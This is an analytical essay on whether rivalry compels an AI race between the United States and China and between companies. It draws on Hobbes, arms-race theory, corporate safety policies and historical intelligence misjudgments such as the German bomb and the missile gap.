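# Security dilemma and arms race theory in arguments for an AI race

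## The argument that rivalry compels a race

The AI race argument holds that a country or company has to develop artificial intelligence quickly because its rivals will do so whatever it decides. Its proponents often add that they would prefer a slower pace but that rivalry leaves them no choice. The reasoning comes from the theory of international conflict, especially work on arms races and the security dilemma. In an arms race, adversaries compete to build up weapons, reacting to each other. In a security dilemma, many of the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. In the 2020s, American officials, executives and commentators used this reasoning to argue that the United States could not slow down while China was competing with it.

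### How its advocates put it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, gave the best-known early statement of this argument in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. The chapter is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. He expects AI systems to take over AI research and speed it up sharply (an "intelligence explosion"), and he thinks the first country to come out of the explosion could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares this to the Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of twenty or thirty years destroyed the Iraqi army in a hundred-hour ground campaign and lost 292 dead. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might give as large an advantage, and that a lead of months might be enough in a very fast explosion.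 He even expects the leader to be able to find and disable an opponent's nuclear forces.

The rest of the case concerns China. In 2024 Aschenbrenner judged Chinese laboratories to be well behind, and wrote of what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party woke up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive work. He nevertheless advised Americans to plan as if China would make an all-out effort. He says he does not know the party's intentions, but he fears them for reasons that include the detention of a million Uyghurs and the threat to Taiwan. He calls a safety treaty "fanciful" because a government that cheated with a secret crash program could gain a permanent lead, and he concludes that the United States must win. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, reported that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment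 fund built on the same thesis. His financial interest in rapid progress is a reason to check his premises, though it does not make them false.

An official version of the argument followed in January 2026, when Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, sent the Pentagon's leadership an AI strategy. The Department of War (2026) memorandum states that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins." Hegseth asks commanders to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting AI systems to act as their makers intend. The newest commercial models are to reach the forces within 30 days of public release. The memorandum lists testing, evaluation and certification as potential "blockers", along with contracting and hiring rules, and allows a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" to waive any requirement that is not in statute.

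Politicians have reduced the argument to slogans. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that when a journalist asked the president in September whether the industry should slow down, he said that the United States leads China and that "whoever wins AI wins." Two days later, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would cost the country its edge over China.

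The argument also influences people who want restraint. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had set off that exchange by calling for slower growth in AI capabilities. Yet in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that declining to build the technology either forgoes its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". The argument applies to companies as well as countries. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher who rejects the reasoning, summarizes it as "if we don't build it, then they will", where "they" may be China or a laboratory across town.

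### The sample argument

Put in order, the reasoning has six premises:

1. The rival is building the same technology.
2. We cannot rely on its intentions.
3. Falling behind would be intolerable.
4. No authority can enforce restraint.
5. So we must build as fast as we can.
6. So checks that cost time, including human approval, must go.

Opponents accept most of this as a fair summary. Goldstein and Salib (2025) wrote *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* after the Chinese company DeepSeek had matched recent American models. They describe much the same argument, in which China has caught up, the loser faces domination or worse, and a country that does not race cannot win, but they dispute every step.

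The advocates do not all accept every premise. Aschenbrenner argues for the first five and treats the sixth as the disaster to avoid. He warns that both sides would abandon caution in a close race, so he wants the United States to have a lead of about two years. It could then use some of that lead to make sure its systems are safe, for instance by pausing for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion. The Department of War memorandum asserts the fifth premise and much of the sixth, but it offers little support for the first four and does not name the rival. Amodei fears authoritarian control of AI but rejects the fifth premise.

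The words "including human approval" in the sample argument go further than any of these advocates do. The Department of War memorandum criticizes slow testing and paperwork but does not propose removing the person who authorizes an action. The sample argument includes the words because they follow from its premises. If every delay is a danger, then so is waiting for a human to sign off before a fast system acts, and anyone who wants to keep that human needs a reason that is not in the first five premises.

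The two steps marked "so" also rest on unstated assumptions. The fifth premise follows from the first four only if building faster still leaves us better off after the rival responds, and if "no authority can enforce restraint" means "no restraint can last". The latter is a much stronger claim, since two parties may keep a bargain because each gains from it. The sixth premise follows from the fifth only if checks take more time than they save, but running a test that catches a fault before deployment can be faster than skipping it.

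### Hobbes and the case for anticipation

The oldest full statement of the logic, in chapter 13 of the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), already contains much of the modern argument. Hobbes asks how people would live without a government. He assumes they are roughly equal. Some are stronger or cleverer than others, but the weakest can still kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. Strength therefore makes nobody safe. Because people are roughly equal, two who want the same thing and cannot both have it each think they can get it, and they become enemies. Anyone who plants a field or builds a house can expect others to come together and take it, and the robbers then face the same danger from the next group.

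This leads to what Hobbes calls diffidence, by which he means distrust. He writes that the most reasonable protection against it is "anticipation", which means mastering as many others as one can, by force or trickery, until no remaining power is great enough to be a threat. Anticipation includes gathering power early against people who have done nothing yet, as well as striking first at an enemy who is about to attack.

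The next step in Hobbes's argument matters most for AI. He says some people enjoy conquest and carry it further than their safety requires, while others would gladly live "within modest bounds". The modest would not last long if they only defended themselves while the ambitious grew. So they have to expand too, and Hobbes holds that we should allow them to. The argument requires only a few aggressors and no one to restrain them.

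Hobbes names three causes of quarrel. Competition makes people attack for gain, diffidence for safety, and glory for reputation. Hanson (1984), in *Thomas Hobbes's “highway to peace”*, compares this list to a passage in Thucydides, whom Hobbes had translated, where the Athenians explain that their empire grew out of fear, honor and profit.

Of the three causes, only diffidence, or fear for one's safety, supports the claim that rivalry *compels* a race. A country that races for markets or prestige does so by choice. Much of the 2026 rhetoric is hard to classify this way. "Whoever wins AI wins" could be about survival or about prizes, and the Department of War memorandum refers to "dominance" far more than to danger. Advocates who say they have no choice need to argue that safety requires racing.

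In chapter 14, Hobbes adds that reason tells people to seek peace wherever they have hope of getting it, and to give up their claim to everything provided that others do the same. Someone who disarms alone offers himself as prey. Promises do not solve this problem, because they are easily broken and their force comes from fear of the consequences of breaking them. The fourth premise descends from this argument. Hobbes's remedy is a common power strong enough to keep everyone in awe.

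### From persons to states

No authority above states can enforce agreements between them, a condition that theorists of international relations call anarchy. Anarchy in this sense is compatible with trade, treaties and long periods of peace. Hobbes writes that kings live in the posture of gladiators, with their weapons pointed and their eyes fixed on one another, and that they keep forts and garrisons on their frontiers and spies in their neighbors' countries. He calls this a posture of war. But because kings protect the industry of their subjects by these means, he adds, "there does not follow from it that misery" which individuals suffer when nobody governs them.

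This remark weakens any quick extension of the argument from individuals to states. The argument about individuals depends heavily on their misery. Without government there is no farming, shipping or building, and everyone lives in fear of violent death, so almost any escape is worth accepting. A kingdom with guarded borders is much better off. Its defenses let people farm and trade, for generations if need be, while the hostility goes on. A modest state can therefore stand on the defensive, which was hopeless for the modest individual.

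An advocate who applies the logic to the United States and China therefore has to show that AI would strip states of this protection. Aschenbrenner tries to do so by claiming that submarines could become vulnerable and that one side could gain a lead nobody could ever close, which would leave a modern state as exposed as the lone man in the wild. But Hobbes thought individuals were in danger because no one's advantage lasts, since the weak can always combine against the strong, while Aschenbrenner fears that one side's advantage might last forever. That raises the stakes, but it also makes the case for racing depend on a forecast about technology, which Hobbes's authority does not support.

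Hobbes also limits anticipation, which he permits because it is "no more than his own conservation requireth". A person who masters a neighbor controls the power he has gained, but a developer who skips tests to get ahead may lose control of its AI systems, meaning that they act on aims their makers did not intend and can no longer correct. Hobbes's reasoning does not justify a precaution against others that puts one's own survival at greater risk.

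Hanson doubts the common view of Hobbes as a founder of the "realist" school, which treats rivalry between states as permanent. Hobbes said that his purpose was to show the highway to peace, and Hanson finds many signs that he meant his political and educational reforms to improve relations between states too. The logic of anticipation holds whether or not Hanson is right, but a writer who cites Hobbes to prove that an international race is inevitable claims more than chapter 13 contains.

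A modest state, now called a status-quo state, wants to keep what it has and would accept others doing the same. An ambitious state, now called greedy or, by some writers, revisionist, wants to expand even when it is secure. The second premise of the sample argument deliberately leaves open which kind China is. We may be unable to rely on China's intentions because it is greedy, or because it is a status-quo state that might become afraid. The difference matters a great deal for policy, but China and the United States each have trouble telling which kind the other is. Aschenbrenner wants an American lead in order to protect free countries and then to "enforce safety norms on the rest of the world". *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi 2026), in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who see even the American call for a slowdown as a way of containing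 China.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that a state that wins a decisive advantage in superintelligence might replace anarchy with hierarchy, but that an AI beyond human control might end up at the top of that hierarchy instead.

### The theories and the premises they test

The line of theory runs from Hobbes (1651) through Lewis Fry Richardson (1939), John Herz (1950), Herbert Butterfield (1951), Thomas Schelling (1960) and Robert Jervis (1976 and 1978) to those who wrote about AI races in the 2010s and 2020s.

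Their work bears on different premises. Whether the rival is building the same technology is a factual question, and evidence about Chinese funding, chips and policy can settle much of it. The kind of race also matters, because companies competing for customers may cut safety tests even without a foreign enemy. This affects the sixth premise as much as the first.

Herz and Butterfield explained how peaceful states arm out of fear. Their account bears on whether we can rely on a rival's intentions, and so do the signs that distinguish a true security dilemma from a contest with a greedy state. Whether falling behind would be intolerable depends on what each side stands to gain and lose, including from loss of control, and on whether AI makes it easier to attack or to defend. Jervis made the balance between attack and defense central to the subject. We can test the fourth premise against the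 record of arms control.

The fifth faces two challenges: the claim that states that want only security need not always compete, and Richardson's attempt to measure whether one side's build-up drives the other's. For the sixth, which holds that human approval must give way to speed, the relevant work is Schelling's analysis of two sides that are each tempted to strike first because each fears the other will.

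## Arms races, market races and races to the bottom on safety

The first premise of the sample argument refers to an unnamed rival. For an American company, the rival could be the Chinese government, a Chinese company or another laboratory in San Francisco. These rivals want different things, and losing to each would have different consequences. Anyone who argues from "a race" therefore has to say who is competing, for what, and how the loser would be harmed.

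### What counts as an arms race

The Harvard political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, defined an arms race as "a progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or coalitions, resulting from "conflicting purposes or mutual fears". When many states arm at once, Huntington sees either several separate pairs of rivals or no race at all. Each side must also be responding to the other, so it is not an arms race when a government buys weapons to help an industry, to reduce unemployment, or because it thinks it needs them whatever other countries do. Huntington's example is the US Navy, which grew in the 1880s and 1890s for reasons apparently unrelated to any other power.

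He lists 13 races, from an Anglo-French naval race that began in 1840 to the Soviet-American nuclear one. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted the essay in 1987, its editors counted five finished races that ended in war and three that ended in arms control, and judged that the rest had petered out. That last group is too large, since it includes the Anglo-German naval race, which they date to 1898–1912, even though the two countries went to war in 1914.

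The strategist Colin Gray used a looser definition in 1971. It requires competitors to regard each other as adversaries, increase or improve their weapons quickly, and plan their forces in light of what the other side does. They need not be states. Gray's article, which appears in Perlego's online collection of book excerpts, *The Arms Race*, opens with the example of the Ulster Volunteers and the Irish Volunteers, who armed against each other between 1910 and 1914. He also warns that it is very hard in practice to separate arming for domestic reasons from arming against a rival, and that a rival will probably react either way. This matters for AI because American data centers may alarm Beijing even if companies build them purely for profit.

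### Three other kinds of race

A technology race is a competition to develop a useful technology or put it to work. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the defense analyst Paul Scharre uses the industrial revolution to show how disastrous losing one can be. Between 1830 and 1890, national product per head more than doubled in Britain and Germany but grew by only 7 percent in Russia, which industrialized late. China made roughly a third of the world's manufactured goods in 1790 and 6 percent in 1900. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land. This race took generations, and the countries that gained were those that adopted the new machines early across their economies. Scharre likewise expects the larger long-term benefits of AI to come from civilian uses.

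A market race is a competition between firms for customers, money, staff or a first product. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, puts much of the contest between the United States and China in this category, because the leading companies are driven by profit and are not building weapons, and revenue and market share are the most reliable measures of their success. The loser of a market race loses sales and may go out of business, though in AI a firm's losses may be temporary. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI products have few of the network effects that protect a first mover, and that users increasingly switch between models according to cost and convenience.

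In a race to the bottom on safety, rivals cut tests, safeguards or rules because each fears that the others will. This kind of race has no prize of its own and can start among competitors in any of the other races.

| Race | Who competes | Prize | What the loser suffers | Authority above them | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | States that see each other as adversaries | A more favorable balance of military power | Coercion or defeat in war; often only wasted money | None | Deterrence, arms control |
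| Technology race | States, through their companies and laboratories | Wealth, prestige, influence over standards | Slower growth and lost influence; over generations, sometimes foreign rule | None | Investment, education, faster adoption |
| Market race | Firms | Customers, money, staff, a first product | Lost sales; at worst, bankruptcy | A government, for firms in one country | Competition law, liability, safety rules |
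| Race to the bottom on safety | Firms or states already competing | Time and money saved on safeguards | Careful competitors fall behind; accidents hurt everyone, including bystanders | A government, for firms in one country; none for states | A minimum standard that binds every competitor |

### The dispute over the label

By 2019 "AI arms race" was a common phrase in headlines, and specialists had begun to object to it. Heather Roff, then at the University of Cambridge, argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) that the label was inaccurate and potentially dangerous. The editors noted in their introduction to her article that AI is many technologies, most of them probably not military.

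Scharre made the fullest case in 2021, arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile, and that military spending on it was too small for an arms race. He used a 1979 definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace, who described an arms race as abnormally fast growth in the military budgets of two or more rivals at the same time. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation and arms race growth at more than 10 percent, sometimes 20 to 25 percent. Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put the share at roughly 1 percent and described the rivalry between the United States and China as an "adoption competition".

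This test is poor at detecting a race in AI. Wallace's thresholds apply to the growth of whole military budgets, and Scharre's figure is a share of one budget. If the Pentagon had doubled its AI spending in 2021, its total budget would have grown by less than 1 percent. Most of the money is also private. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, mentions capital spending of up to $9 trillion over five years. Scharre had anticipated this objection and replied that private investment makes "arms" a worse description, because most of it does not go into weapons. That is a good answer if civilian AI remains civilian. But Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects commercial laboratories' systems to be able to disable nuclear forces, would count the data centers as armaments. The dispute over the word "arms" therefore reflects a disagreement about what civilian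 AI will be able to do in war.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It finds that scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a label for AI competition as a whole, because AI has uses across the economy, but accept that the competition could include an arms race in military AI. Many of them write "technology race" instead.

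The case for calling AI competition an arms race is strongest for weapons. Arbel and Tokson report that both Russia and Ukraine use drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports that several states are spending more on autonomous systems, but leaves open whether this is an arms race or ordinary modernization. The international relations theorist Barry Buzan observed that fast technical change makes the two hard to tell apart. He reserved "arms racing" for the extreme end of a scale that has routine upkeep of forces at the other end. Even Scharre accepts the phrase in the biologists' sense, for predators and prey that evolve against each other. He thinks armies could compete in this way over the speed of their decisions, and both could end up worse off.

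Calling AI competition an arms race can also do harm. Scharre advised governments to avoid the phrase because it might encourage other states to cut their testing. Arbel and Tokson go further and argue that officials who treat AI as a race help to create one, since each country's investment looks like hostile intent to the other. Katja Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, objects that the label assumes moving fast is good for the companies. She accepts that they are moving fast and say they are racing, but denies that doing so is clearly good for them, even on selfish grounds.

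Ferguson describes two barely controlled races, one between about five companies (he says there could be as few as two or as many as a dozen) and the other between the United States and China. He argues that less competition between the superpowers would reduce the need for what he calls "mafia-like behavior" by the leading American companies.

### Race claims as a case against regulation

Many advocates start from the race between countries and draw a conclusion about the race between companies. Arbel and Tokson quote a technology lobbyist who supported a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025, but Congress did not enact it. The lobbyist said that "we're in a race with China" and that separate state rules would "only slow us down". Here "we" refers to the United States, but "us" refers mainly to the companies that would have to comply. To connect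 the two, the lobbyist would have to show that the cost of compliance is large enough to change the country's position relative to China.

In May 2026 President Trump postponed an executive order that would have created a voluntary system for federal agencies to review advanced models before release. Ferguson quotes him as saying that "we're leading China" and that he did not want to "get in the way of that". In June he signed a weaker order, which asks some companies to submit powerful models for voluntary review 30 days before public release. A delay before release holds up sales, but the laboratory can still use its model and continue its research. The delay therefore matters much more in a market race than in a contest between states.

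Earlier release can even help the foreign rival. Arbel and Tokson give the example of o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering, which came out in September 2024. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1. DeepSeek also built smaller versions of R1 on Llama, a model that Meta had released openly. Yet in August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in favor of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues.

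People with money at stake often make these claims. Ferguson reports that Leading the Future, a political action committee, says AI rules would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". The committee raised more than $125 million in a year, and its backers include Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He does not dispute that there is a race, but asks whether deregulation would help a country win it, and identifies three assumptions that would have to be true for it to help.

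One argument for racing assumes that a lead lasts. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. This weakens the hope of a permanent victory, but a supporter of racing could answer that delay is riskier when a rival is so close behind.

The second is that rules slow companies down substantially. Abiri cites evidence that well-designed rules can encourage innovation, and a review that found they generally have small effects on competitiveness. As he acknowledges, much of this research is about environmental regulation. A car maker has years to adapt to an emissions standard, while an AI company may replace its best model within months, so the evidence only partly applies to AI.

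The third assumption, that speed without safeguards makes a country safer, is the weakest. Abiri points out that the same unregulated systems could help adversaries spread disinformation or help small groups make biological weapons, and that developers might deploy systems they cannot control.

### Companies have a government above them

The fourth premise, that no authority can enforce restraint, is roughly true of the United States and China but false of American companies. Congress can pass a law that binds all of them at once, and a company that obeys it loses nothing to domestic competitors that must obey it too.

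Scharre illustrates the difference with stock markets. Automated trading at superhuman speed contributed to sudden crashes, so regulators introduced "circuit breakers", which halt trading when prices move too fast. Firms therefore did not have to trust each other to slow down. States have no such regulator and would have to agree on restraint themselves.

Ferguson lists American precedents. The securities industry accepted a regulatory system after the Wall Street crash, and the Federal Aviation Administration enforces aviation safety. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, every nuclear utility joined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The securities industry is the closest match, because brokers compete directly for customers, whereas most utilities in 1979 had regional monopolies and risked little by cooperating.

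The US government has so far chosen not to do the same for AI. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI and to stop states from regulating its development. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a budget of $10 million. An executive can therefore truthfully say that nobody is restraining his competitors. But the government could restrain them, and an executive who is funding a campaign against laws that would do so is especially poorly placed to claim otherwise.

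An American law would not bind Chinese companies, which limits what domestic law can achieve. With such a law in place, the argument that companies are compelled to race would rest entirely on the race between states, not on competition with other American companies. Arbel and Tokson note that rich countries also regulate medicines, toxic chemicals and cars, weighing the benefits of technological leadership against the harm that unregulated markets can do. They see no reason to treat AI differently.

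### Are developers lowering their safeguards?

Evidence of a race to the bottom has to show that someone reduced a safeguard and did so because of a rival. Scharre's best-documented case meets only the first condition. Four crashes during the development of the V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft with tilting rotors, killed 30 service members. Under schedule pressure, the program had carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition that later caused a crash in which 19 people died. The case makes Scharre's fear about AI plausible because it shows that armed forces will skip tests to save time, but the pressure came from a funding deadline and no foreign competitor was involved.

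AI companies provide more direct evidence in their safety frameworks, which set out their commitments on testing and safeguards. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. It dropped that approach in February 2026. A later version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

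For AI that could replace the rare experts needed to create new biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers protect their models against even well-resourced thieves. But in its own plan for such models, it promises only that protections will be at least as strong as those it already applies to less dangerous ones.

Anthropic gives competition as its reason for dropping its promise to pause dangerous AI development. If one developer paused while others continued, it writes, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". This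 is close to what Hobbes called anticipation, in which a modest party changes its behavior before the ambitious one has done anything.

The change was smaller than it looked. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at GovAI judge that being honest about constraints is better than making commitments a company will not keep, but they worry that other companies will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

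Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made some safeguards conditional. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI promised to announce any such change and keep its protections stronger than the competitor's. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them.

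The clauses that permit weaker safeguards show that leading developers think about safety partly in terms of what their rivals do, but they do not prove that any company has weakened its safeguards. Developers can also make stronger safeguards depend on what rivals do. Anthropic has promised to follow its industry-wide recommendations when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing so. It would prefer independent bodies to decide which developers have to demonstrate that their systems are safe. Where national regulators decide this, it wants countries to harmonize their rules "to avoid a race to the bottom".

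## Checking whether the rival is racing

When American officials speak of a race with another state, they mean China. The first premise of the sample argument is that China is building the same technology, and in one sense it is, since Chinese companies train large AI models and release them to the world. But the argument depends on China trying to reach the most powerful systems first and spending what that takes. China might instead be a follower that stays close behind the leader, partly by copying, or a user that mainly wants to apply the technology in its own economy. In either case, the argument for racing is much weaker.

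Governments have misjudged their rivals on this point before, in both directions.

### The German bomb

The United States began work on the atomic bomb because it feared that Germany would get one first. The fear was reasonable. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and in April 1939 the German government started a uranium program and banned uranium exports (Quinn 2014, *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*). Germany was also stockpiling heavy water, and according to The New York Review of Books, the only use anyone could think of for it was to start a chain reaction in uranium. According to the Department of Energy's official history, refugee physicists such as Leo Szilard and Edward Teller thought it their duty to warn Americans that Hitler would willingly use an atomic bomb.

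Germany had given up on building an atomic bomb by the time the United States committed most of the money for its own. In June 1942 Werner Heisenberg, who led the German project, told a military delegation that he was sceptical about a bomb, and Germany then abandoned the idea, according to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*. Six months later, on December 28, 1942, President Roosevelt approved full-scale plants, and the cost eventually passed $2 billion, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. DW's *Why didn't the Nazis beat Oppenheimer to the nuclear bomb?* reports that the Manhattan Project employed 500,000 people, while the German programs involved fewer than a thousand scientists.

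The Allies had signs well before the end of the war that Germany would not get a bomb. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) writes that British scientists learned this in the summer of 1943, but that the Americans did not accept their conclusion. The Alsos Mission, an American unit that followed the armies into Europe to find out how far the Germans had got, settled the question at Strasbourg in November 1944, eight months before the first American test. Its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, found documents there proving that Germany had no bomb and was far behind even on reactors.

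The Manhattan Project continued because it had acquired other purposes. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, describes a gradual shift from building a deterrent to building a first-strike weapon, as attention moved from Germany to Japan. According to the museum, the physicist Joseph Rotblat recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying in March 1944 that the bomb's true purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Rotblat left late that year, once it was clear that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, but very few of his colleagues did the same.

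The Allies knew a good deal about Germany's capacity to build an atomic bomb but almost nothing about what it had decided to do. Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* draws on conversations that the British secretly recorded among ten German scientists detained after the war. Heisenberg told the others that in the spring of 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 men. No outsider could have guessed that from a list of German physicists and uranium stocks. The Germans had misjudged their rival too, and at first did not believe the news of Hiroshima.

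Against Hitler, even a small chance of a German bomb probably justified starting the project. It could not justify continuing after Strasbourg.

### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, a few weeks after testing an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. American intelligence agencies then tried to forecast how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would deploy. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), an internal review written by the analyst Howard Stoertz in 1968, describes how inaccurate the forecasts were. They contributed to a political crisis over a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor, but Stoertz concluded that they did not cause it. He blamed the impression made by Soviet missile development and space flights since the summer of 1957, and public comparisons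 of estimated Soviet forces with planned American ones.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs or launchers | When |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 | mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | mid-1961 |
| September 1961, Air Force dissent | about 50 | mid-1961 |
| September 1961, agreed estimate | 10–25 | September 1961 |
| Actual number | 4 | about 1961 |

The last figure comes from Military Wiki and includes prototypes for interim use. The CIA's review confirms that even the estimate of 10–25 was somewhat high.

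The analysts had good evidence about Soviet missile tests, which they could monitor, but very little about production or deployment. They decided that a lack of evidence for missile sites did not mean there were none, and assumed a large, steady build-up because the Soviet Union was capable of one and the missiles seemed so valuable to it. In a draft briefing from February 1961, Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimates, admitted that the evidence was so poor that the analysts would have preferred to give no numbers at all. They gave numbers anyway because the threat was grave and American defense planners needed them.

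Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first intercontinental missiles and wait for a better model. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which reproduces the September estimate, also lists some 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe. The agencies' earlier estimates of these had been about right. The Soviet Union was building missiles in earnest, but most were medium-range and had different targets from the intercontinental ones.

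Several people gained from the error. John F. Kennedy took up the missile gap in August 1958 while preparing to run for re-election to the Senate. A year later the columnist Joseph Alsop claimed that the Soviet Union would have 1,500 ICBMs by 1963 and the United States only 130. Within the intelligence community, the Air Force, which would operate most new American missiles, often gave higher numbers than the CIA, while the Army often gave lower ones. Each service's estimates suited its budget, though both services may have been sincere. Moscow also gained by cultivating an image of great strength in ICBMs without paying for them.

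In *Why policymakers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), Haydn Belfield and a co-author recommend vigorous intelligence gathering and sober assessment before any new sprint. They use the political scientist Charles Glaser's term "suboptimal arming" for a build-up that does not suit a state's actual security situation. They also accept that some sprints are justified.

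### A rival that was racing

The United States correctly feared that the Soviet Union was building an atomic bomb, but expected it to take longer than it did. In 1949 the CIA thought that the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1950 and the most likely one mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949. The device closely copied the American plutonium bomb, whose design the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed to Soviet intelligence while working at Los Alamos.

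The United States had helped to draw the Soviet Union into the race. Walker finds it hard to imagine the Soviet Union making a comparable effort without the Manhattan Project and the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. On that view, racing against a German bomb that did not exist led directly to the arms race with the Soviet Union.

History shows that a rival's abilities are poor evidence of its decisions, but not that fears of a rival are usually false. For China, the useful evidence is what its leaders and companies have chosen to do with the money, chips and people they have.

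### What China has chosen

China's State Council announced a plan in 2017 for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* identifies that plan as the origin of American fears of losing a race. Later plans are mostly about using AI. The AI+ Initiative, the government's most comprehensive AI strategy, concentrates on spreading AI through industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. China's 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The main economic planning agency compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

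Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI governance, and the researcher Kristy Loke made a similar case in The Wire China in 2025. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and that there was no sign of a state crash program like the Manhattan Project. China's leaders had also spoken in favor of cooperation on safety. At the 2025 World AI Conference, Premier Li Qiang presented a plan that called for global solidarity to keep AI safe and controllable. Such statements are easy to make, and the economist Alex Capri argues in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* (2026) that Beijing uses the language of safety, and bodies such as the United Nations, to promote Chinese standards and companies.

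In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues concluded that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they find that China, at least in public, does not obviously talk or act as if it were trying to build superintelligence first. They also doubt that Washington has raced consistently, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls and allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

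A secret program would not show up in public plans, but the secrecy itself can be noticed. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on fission, concluded that the Allies were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Chinese AI companies, by contrast, have released many of their best models for anyone to download, with the government's support, which is hard to reconcile with a crash program.

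A better objection is that the evidence may be out of date. Much of Rendall and colleagues' evidence on Chinese aims comes from 2025 and early 2026, and AI has improved greatly since then. They themselves cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

### Money, chips and models

Chinese spending on AI is far lower than American spending. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion by early 2026, including the proceeds of its initial public offering, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Transformer also reports that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralize computing power, as a state-led attempt at AGI on the American model would require. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution describes Chinese developers as "racing along other axes of progress", such as efficiency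 and adoption.

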